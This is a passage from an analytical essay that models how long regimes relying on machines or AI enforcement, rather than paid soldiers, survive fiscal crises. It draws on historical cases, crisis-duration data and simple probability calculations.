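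The loyalty condition can partly explain why Russia's nuclear scientists stayed. Other jobs in Russia paid badly or didn't exist, so *u* was low. Many of the scientists lived in closed cities, where their housing and community were tied to the laboratory. People who knew secrets couldn't travel freely, so the foreign wage was out of reach for most of them. Unpaid wages may also have kept people from leaving. If a technician earning $60,000 is owed six months' wages, and believes he will get the $30,000 if the ruler survives, the premium he needs at *s* = 0.9 drops from about $11,000 to $8,000. The Ivorian mutineers likewise wanted their debtor to survive.

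Money doesn't explain much of this loyalty. Physicists who had spent their lives on the Soviet deterrent often believed in it, and their pride in the work didn't depend on being paid on time. A ruler who relies on automated enforcement should be careful about counting on the same loyalty. The physicists were attached to the laboratory and the country rather than to a ruler, and they had kept working for the new state after the old one collapsed in 1991. No one asked them to help put down a crowd, either. Warheads also still work as a deterrent after a year of little attention, so the state had time to recover and the scientists had very little hold-up power.

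The Western grants also complicate the lesson. The United States, the European Union and Japan paid Russian weapons scientists to do civilian research because they feared where the scientists might otherwise go. In effect, foreigners supplemented *w* for a government that couldn't pay it. A ruler whose technicians track dissidents, and who may be under sanctions, can't expect the same help.

Pay alone explains loyalty poorly in these three cases. The Homafaran earned less than they could have elsewhere and the Venezuelans earned more, yet both groups left, while the Russians went unpaid and mostly stayed. The two groups that turned on their ruler had a cause they cared about and good reason to think he was about to fall, and the Russians had neither.

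### Rival teams, foreign specialists and AI

A ruler who knows this will try to depend less on any one group. The cheapest way is to divide his technicians into teams that can't easily combine. Suppose two teams each do half the repairs on the force of 8,000. If one strikes, the other can only just keep the force at its minimum. With three equal teams, if one strikes, the other two can maintain about 5,300 machines. For this to work, every team must be able to service every machine, so the teams have to share manuals and passwords, which would also let any one of them sabotage the whole force. Teams that get on badly will also be slow to tell each other about faults.

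The Shah took division to an extreme. His service chiefs reported to him separately, he barred them from dealing with one another, and he put personal enemies next to each other in the chain of command. This spared him a military coup. But when he left, the generals couldn't plan together, which Roberts thinks did as much as anything to leave the armed forces helpless. Rivalry also doesn't prevent a general loss of confidence, because two teams that dislike each other can read the same news and both conclude that the ruler is finished.

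His successors used similar methods on the same air force. A 1984 CIA report, quoted in The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*, found that the clerical government controlled it by attaching political advisers to the bases, bribing key officers with consumer goods and playing officers and technicians off against each other. These methods worked in the sense that the air force didn't overthrow anyone, but they reduced its readiness. In the summer of 1981, after an air force pilot had flown the deposed president Abolhassan Bani-Sadr out of the country, the regime grounded the aircraft, imprisoned about 200 pilots and crew, and set up a panel of clerics to authorise each flight. Pilots got only the minimum of fuel. Frantzman finds that the air force shot down no Iraqi planes between mid-May and the start of September, and says it had basically ceased to function in the middle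 of a war.

The CIA estimated that only 10 to 15 of Iran's 70 remaining F-14 fighters were operational by 1984. The main reason was a shortage of spare parts, which the United States had stopped selling, rather than suspicion of the technicians. Crews were stripping some aircraft to keep others flying. But a ruler in a fiscal crisis will also be short of parts, and the time his mechanics spend answering to a political officer is time they can't spend on repairs.

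Foreign specialists have no relatives in the crowd, and they usually want to go home with their wages. Nadimi, writing for the Washington Institute, a think tank, notes that the Islamic Republic later relied on Georgian technicians to help keep the Revolutionary Guards' Su-25 attack aircraft flying. But foreign specialists are unreliable in a fiscal crisis, because they expect foreign currency and have no other reason to stay once the ruler stops paying. Their governments can also call them home. The Shah's air force depended completely on foreign aircraft and equipment, and on foreigners for depot maintenance, according to the CIA's *National Intelligence Survey 33; Iran; Armed Forces*. When relations with Washington broke down, the American advisers left, and the F-14s suffered most. The advisers' presence had already done damage, because Khomeini could tell Iranian soldiers that Americans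 were really running their army. Roberts says this claim was false but played on what people already felt.

The local staff will resent the newcomers too. Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl (2025), in *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies*, studied armies around the world from 1948 to 2015 and found that mutinies became more likely after a state started recruiting foreigners. They think that local soldiers fear for their wages and promotion, and see the policy as a sign that the ruler means to replace them. Once the foreigners were in place, they seemed to help. Wars, at home or abroad, were associated with mutinies only in armies that had no foreign recruits, perhaps because the foreigners took on some of the work that local soldiers hated. The study covers soldiers who join the army and swear its oath, whereas most foreign technicians would be contractors, who work for profit outside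 the chain of command. Still, a ruler would have to bring the foreigners in well before a crisis, while he still had the money to get through the resentment.

AI that does the technicians' work would remove the loyalty condition for everyone it replaced, because a program has no outside wage. If AI improved until 50 people could oversee what 5,000 used to do, their wages would be trivial, but each of them would be worth far more to an opponent. If they could alter the model, they could change what every machine does at once, which no repairman could do. The ruler would also have to trust whoever built the model, since it may carry the secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

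The transition to machines that need no technicians is the dangerous part for the ruler. The loyalty condition assumed a permanent premium, but a technician who expects a machine to take his job in five years counts only five years of it. At a discount rate of 0.1, those five years are worth about 39% of a permanent premium. To keep him, the ruler has to pay a premium of about $28,000 a year instead of $11,000 when *s* is 0.9, and about $85,000 instead of $33,000 when it is 0.3. The soldiers who mutinied when foreigners arrived seem to have reasoned similarly. A ruler who announces that he will soon need no technicians therefore has to pay more to keep the ones who are installing the replacement.

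## The length of the crisis against the time machines last

If nothing else goes wrong, a ruler whose machines last 2.8 years without repair survives a two-year crisis but falls in a four-year one. Whether machines free him from the fiscal check therefore depends on the length of his crises as much as on the quality of his equipment.

### What counts as delayed, weakened or removed

Let *D* be the length of a crisis, during which the ruler can't pay for enforcement in full. Let *F* be how long his regime would last if the crisis never ended. He falls if *F* is shorter than *D*. Let *F*_S and *F*_M be the values of *F* with soldiers and with machines, and let *P*_S and *P*_M be the share of crises that bring him down in each case.

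- Machines have delayed the check if *F*_M is longer than *F*_S but a long enough crisis would still end the regime.
- They have weakened it if *P*_M is smaller than *P*_S but above zero.
- They have removed it if *P*_M is zero.

Automated enforcement can delay a ruler's fall in a single crisis, and it can weaken the fiscal check across all the crises he might face. Suppose soldiers always stop serving after one year without pay, and machines always stop working after 2.8 years without upkeep. A four-year crisis ends both regimes, but the one with machines falls 1.8 years later. A two-year crisis ends only the regime with soldiers. The ruler with machines gets his revenue back before they fail, so he can pay his bills and escapes the check.

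Delay therefore weakens the check whenever some crises end after the soldiers would have failed and before the machines do. If crises last three years on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, about 32% of them end between those two dates. Delay would leave the check just as strong only if no crises ended in that window. *P*_M can also be larger than *P*_S, in which case machines have made the check stronger.

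### How long crises last

*Fiscal Crises*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study by Gerling, Medas and colleagues (2017), counted 436 fiscal crises in 188 countries between 1970 and 2015. It classed a year as a crisis year if a government defaulted on or restructured its debt, took a large IMF loan, let inflation or domestic arrears rise sharply, or lost the confidence of lenders. It treated two crises separated by a single good year as one. The average crisis lasted almost six years, ranging from 3.8 years in advanced countries to 6.6 in low-income ones. Thirty countries, including Sierra Leone, Burundi and Egypt, spent more than half of the period in crisis.

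*The cost of waiting* (Gamboa Arbelaez, Moreno Badia and Presbitero, 2025) uses an updated version of these data and gives similar figures, with an average of 5.7 years overall, 6.4 in low-income countries, 5.3 in emerging economies and 3.4 in advanced ones. Both studies left out unfinished crises, which probably makes their averages too low, because longer crises are more likely to be still running when the data end.

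Falls in national income are much shorter. Bjørnskov (2022), in *Coups and Economic Crises*, identified 1,280 of them in 180 countries from 1950 to 2019, counting each from when income per head fell after a year of growth until it grew again. Most lasted about two years, and about half a year longer under military dictators. In civilian and military dictatorships, 55% ended within a year, while those that lasted longer averaged three to four years.

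Few of these sources give medians, which matter because a few very long crises can raise the average. *Regaining Market Access* (Richmond and Dias, 2007) gives them for Latin American governments that had settled a default between 1980 and 2005. Governments regained partial access to foreign lenders after a median of 1.0 year and an average of 1.8, and full access after a median of 4.0 years and an average of 4.8. These waits came on top of the default itself. Inflation also took three to four years on average to come back down after the large surges of the past three decades. In Angola, prices rose by more than 40% in almost half the years between 1915 and 2006.

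Some defaults last for generations. Mises Wiki's *Sovereign debt default*, a weaker source than the others, gives 69 years for Russia's default of 1918 and reports that Greece's default of 1826 shut it out of foreign capital markets for 53 years. None of these figures measures *D* directly. The Soviet government, for example, paid an enormous army and secret police for most of those 69 years. Refusing to repay foreigners can even leave a ruler with more money for his soldiers.

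The right measure would be how long governments fall behind on soldiers' wages or equipment upkeep, but nobody has collected this data across countries. Gerling and colleagues included domestic arrears in their definition of a fiscal crisis, but their proxy is available mainly for rich countries and starts around the 1990s. Since a government can be in a fiscal crisis and still pay its soldiers, *D* is probably shorter than the six-year average. Three years is reasonable only as an illustration.

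### One model of soldiers and machines

Suppose, then, that crises last three years on average and are equally likely to end at any time, however long they have already lasted. In mathematical terms their length is exponentially distributed, and they end at a rate *x* of 1/3 a year. Suppose also that unpaid soldiers break the regime, through a coup, mass desertion or defection, at a rate *b* of 0.3 a year. The crisis and the regime are then in a race, and the chance that the regime ends first is

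*P*_S = *b* / (*b* + *x*) = 0.3 / 0.633, or 47%.

Machines that only wear out are safe until the holdout time *T* and useless afterwards. They fail the ruler in every crisis that lasts longer than *T*. With *T* at 2.8 years, the example force with no repairs,

*P*_M = e^(−*xT*), or 40%.

Now add events that stop the whole force at once, such as a supplier's cut-off, at the earlier rate *c* of 0.1 a year. Suppose that nobody can put the damage right until the crisis ends. The ruler falls if such an event comes before the end of the crisis, or if the crisis lasts beyond *T*. Together these give

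*P*_M = *c* / (*c* + *x*) + [*x* / (*c* + *x*)] × e^(−(*c* + *x*)*T*), or 46%.

The machines' advantage has almost disappeared. The ruler falls in 47 crises out of 100 with soldiers and in 46 with machines. The rates are this close only because of the particular inputs chosen, as the table shows by halving and doubling each one in turn.

| Input changed | Soldiers end the regime in | Machines fail the regime in |
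|---|---|---|
| None | 47% of crises | 46% of crises |
| Crises last 1.5 years on average | 31% | 23% |
| Crises last 6 years on average | 64% | 67% |
| Soldiers break the regime at 0.15 a year | 31% | 46% |
| Soldiers break the regime at 0.6 a year | 64% | 46% |
| Holdout time of 1.4 years | 47% | 65% |
| Holdout time of 5.5 years | 47% | 30% |
| Whole-force failures at 0.05 a year | 47% | 43% |
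| Whole-force failures at 0.2 a year | 47% | 52% |

The length of crises has the largest effect on how often regimes fall, but longer crises make regimes fall more often whether they rely on soldiers or machines. The choice between the two depends mainly on how quickly unpaid soldiers break a regime and how long unfunded machines last. Machines help most in short crises, because they almost never wear out before the money returns. Once the average crisis is longer than about 3.4 years, the ruler is slightly better off with soldiers, since some armies put up with arrears for longer than any machine lasts without repair. At the 5.7-year average from Gamboa Arbelaez and colleagues, the regime falls in 63% of crises with soldiers and 66% with machines.

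The yearly rate at which unpaid soldiers break a regime is the least certain number. Britain's sailors mutinied within days of a pay cut, while Iran's forces seem to have gone at least eight months with some arrears and no general revolt. Schiel and colleagues put the chance of a coup attempt one year after a mutiny at about 2.1%. At that rate, unpaid soldiers would bring down the regime in only 6% of three-year crises, and preventing this would be a poor reason for a ruler to replace them with machines. The true rate is probably higher, because many of those mutineers had already got their money and because regimes can collapse without a coup, as Syria's did. But the evidence does not point to 0.3 in particular.

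The assumption that crises end at a steady rate is also inaccurate. Gamboa Arbelaez and colleagues found that the longer a country has been in a fiscal crisis, the harder it is to get out. One way to model this is to assume that half of all crises are short, averaging one year, and half are long, averaging five. The overall average is still three years, but a crisis that has lasted four years is very likely to be one of the long ones. Soldiers then end the regime in 42% of crises, and machines fail to protect it in 38%. The machines gain a little because so many crises end before wear becomes serious.

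### If the technicians leave

The whole force also stops at once if the technicians defect, so their defection rate adds to *c*. An extra 0.02 a year, or one walkout in 50 years of crisis, would eliminate the machines' remaining advantage. At 0.1 a year, machines fail the regime in 52% of crises. If technicians are as likely to defect as unpaid soldiers, at 0.3 a year, the figure is 60%, because the ruler then has all the risks of an army as well as equipment that wears out. By the loyalty condition, technicians who expect the regime to fall are the hardest to keep loyal, so the rate would probably rise during a long crisis even if it began near zero.

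This applies only to people whose absence stops the machines, such as those who launch the drones or hold the passwords. Losing the repairers does not raise the 46%, because the holdout time of 2.8 years is already based on nobody repairing anything.

How the ruler spends his reduced budget can matter more. In the invented budget, paying every technician in full leaves enough for 12% of normal upkeep and lengthens the holdout time to 3.4 years, which lowers the share of crises he loses from 46% to 41%. Cutting technicians and upkeep in the same proportion lengthens the holdout time to 9.6 years and lowers the share to 24%. But if the anger of the technicians he dismisses doubles the rate of whole-force failures to 0.2 a year, the share rises to 38%.

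A ruler who can afford to keep his force above its minimum indefinitely, which took half the normal repair budget in the earlier example, still faces the check. Even with no wear, he loses 23% of crises if whole-force failures occur at a rate of 0.1 a year. To remove the check, he would need both enough money for repairs and a force that nothing can stop all at once.

### What the model leaves out

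In the model, a ruler falls on the day his working machines drop below the minimum. This overstates the risk of relying on machines, because somebody still has to challenge him. The soldiers' rate needs no such correction, because it already counts regimes that fall, not just armies that stop working. If serious challenges come once every two years on average, the chance that one arrives between the failure of the force and the end of the crisis is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1/3), or 60%. A ruler who relies on machines then loses power in about 28% of crises instead of 46%. With a challenge only every ten years, the figure is 11%. This correction favours machines more than anything in the table, although a fiscal crisis tends to produce more protests than normal years do.

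If the money comes back before anyone has challenged him, a ruler who relies on machines can buy parts, pay the supplier and have a working force again, as Lahore partly did in 2020. A ruler whose soldiers have already overthrown him can't undo it by finding their wages a month later.

Rulers also cut other spending before they stop paying for enforcement. Gamboa Arbelaez and colleagues estimate that five years after a long crisis begins, a country's cumulative public spending per person is 10.6% lower on education and 8.6% lower on health than it would have been without the crisis. Short crises had no significant effect. Their study doesn't cover military spending, and interest payments rose over the same years, so the savings may have gone to lenders instead of soldiers. If such cuts let a ruler pay for enforcement during the first year, only crises longer than a year put him at risk, and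 the shares fall to about 34% with soldiers and 33% with machines, which hardly changes the comparison. But a ruler may be more tempted to skip upkeep than wages, because nobody protests when he does, and he could then enter a crisis with part of his holdout time already gone.

### Whether security makes crises longer

In the calculations so far, the length of a crisis does not depend on the ruler's choice of force. In practice, a ruler who fears his unpaid soldiers has a reason to raise taxes, devalue the currency or settle with lenders quickly, while a ruler with machines can put off all of these. Some rulers do adjust in time. Gerling and colleagues mention that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates made large fiscal adjustments and avoided a crisis by the study's definition. If machines encouraged enough delay to lengthen the average crisis from three years to four, the machines would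 fail the regime in 56% of crises, compared with 47% for soldiers.

Bjørnskov, however, cites research in which crises are shorter when a regime's survival and policies are certain, because firms hold back investment when they can't predict what a government will do. His examples come from the United States in the 1930s and after 2008, when firms were uncertain about policy but no one feared a coup. His own results partly fit this argument. In the year after a successful coup led by civilians, 60% of countries were in an economic crisis, against 36% after a failed one. For military coups, the kind unpaid soldiers would stage, the figures were 44% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. If security shortened the average crisis to two years, the machines would fail before the crisis ended in only 32% of cases.

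Which effect is larger probably depends on the cause of the crisis. A secure ruler loses little by waiting for the oil price to recover, but if his own spending caused the crisis, waiting makes the debt bigger. The evidence that crises get harder to leave as they go on suggests that postponement is dangerous, but it may also reflect that the worst-off countries would have had the longest crises anyway.

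### When the next crisis comes early

Damage from one crisis carries over into the next. After two years without repairs, the example force of 8,000 machines is down to about 4,900, and the ruler has used up two of the 2.8 years he could hold out. If a second crisis began the next day, he could hold out for about nine months, and the chance of the machines failing him would be 78% in the model.

A normal repair budget rebuilds the force only slowly. If the ruler goes back to 2,000 repairs and replacements a year, the number that kept all 8,000 machines working before the crisis, the force recovers to about 6,100 after two years and 7,450 after seven. His holdout times are then 1.7 and 2.5 years. The low-income countries in the data of Gerling and colleagues averaged 3.4 crises of 6.6 years each over 46 years, which left roughly seven years between crises. That is enough time for the force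 to recover if the ruler spends his first good years on machines that already seem to work well enough. Armies also carry damage from one crisis into the next, because deserters are slow to replace.

### Forces that need both soldiers and machines

Every real force today mixes people and machines. Suppose a ruler can put down a challenge only if both his unpaid soldiers and his unfunded machines are still working. The regime then ends as soon as either fails, so it loses more crises than it would with soldiers alone or machines alone. With the original inputs, it loses 60% of them.

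The ruler is much safer if either part can put down a challenge without the other. Enforcement then collapses only if both fail before the crisis ends, and the share falls to 33%. But the ruler has to pay for two complete forces in good years, and the 33% figure is right only if the two don't fail for the same reason. Soldiers who see that the cameras are dead may well conclude that the regime is finished.

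A ruler could instead keep a small number of soldiers for the jobs machines can't do and pay them in full. In the invented budget, the machine ruler had $60 million left after paying his technicians. At $3,000 each, that would keep 20,000 soldiers and leave nothing for parts. He would avoid arrears to soldiers and technicians, but his holdout time would fall from 3.4 years to 2.8. Twenty thousand soldiers are far easier to pay than 300,000, but because he can't do without them, they have hold-up power like that of the technicians. A mixed force can therefore hold out only as long as its weakest indispensable part, and a ruler who has automated nine-tenths of the work may still depend on whether the people who do the remaining tenth get paid.

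### The check as bargaining power

The fiscal check can bring down a ruler, but far more often it forces him to make concessions to the people who enforce his rule. Schiel and colleagues found that only 5% of African mutinies led to coups. In Côte d'Ivoire, the soldiers settled for money and the president stayed in office.

Bjørnskov's model of dictatorship shows where this bargaining power comes from. A ruler has to divide his budget between the armed forces, favoured businesses and himself. Let *M* be what the military gets now, and *M*′ what a group of plotters offers it. The plot succeeds with probability *ω*. Taking part costs the military *J* either way, and failure costs it a further *L*. Supporting the plot is worthwhile when

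*ω* × (*M*′ − *M*) > *J* + (1 − *ω*) × *L*.

The ruler is safe as long as *M* stays high enough to reverse this inequality. Suppose the plotters offer 100, *J* is 5, *L* is 20 and the plot has an even chance of success. The military will then join only if it gains more than 30 from a new ruler, so a ruler who spends 70 on it is safe from this offer. He can't spend much less, even if he never faces a coup.

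Now suppose armed machines guard the palace and the plot's chance of success falls to one in five. The gain would have to be more than 105, which is more than the plotters are offering in total. The ruler could cut the military budget to nothing and a revolt would still not be worthwhile for anyone. The lowest safe budget has fallen from 70 to zero, even though every machine will eventually wear out. Bjørnskov's statistical tests concern the risk of economic crises after coups, not military budgets, so this part of his argument is theory, but it is a fair account of why soldiers' pay is one of the last things an autocrat cuts.

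Machines can therefore end the check's second function, forcing a ruler to pay, but only delay its first, bringing him down. Bringing him down requires a crisis that outlasts his machines or an accident that stops them all, while forcing him to pay requires a threat that someone can carry out soon. At the model's rate, a ruler who refuses his soldiers' demands for three months has a 7% chance of losing power. For a ruler with machines, three months without upkeep carries about a 2% chance, all of it from sudden failures of the whole force and none from wear. For the first two years or so, he will know that he can refuse at little risk. If he still has an army, it regains bargaining power as the machines fail and a plot becomes more likely to succeed, but if he has disbanded it, nobody is left to make the demand.

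Some of the bargaining power moves to the technicians who can stop the force in a day and to suppliers, as Huawei may have shown in Lahore. But they are few, and they mostly want pay for themselves or a better contract. The concessions soldiers won were not always good for the public either, since Côte d'Ivoire's government could otherwise have spent the money on everyone else.

The larger change may be for taxpayers, who never held weapons but had some influence over a ruler with a payroll to meet. In the invented budget, a machine force costs nearly as much as an army in a normal year, so automation does little to reduce the ruler's long-run need for taxes, but it lets him go longer without them. Merchants who close their shops and stop paying taxes might force a ruler with an unpaid army to negotiate within months. Against a machine force with a holdout time of 2.8 years, they would have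 to go without income for that long, while the cameras that still worked recorded who was taking part.
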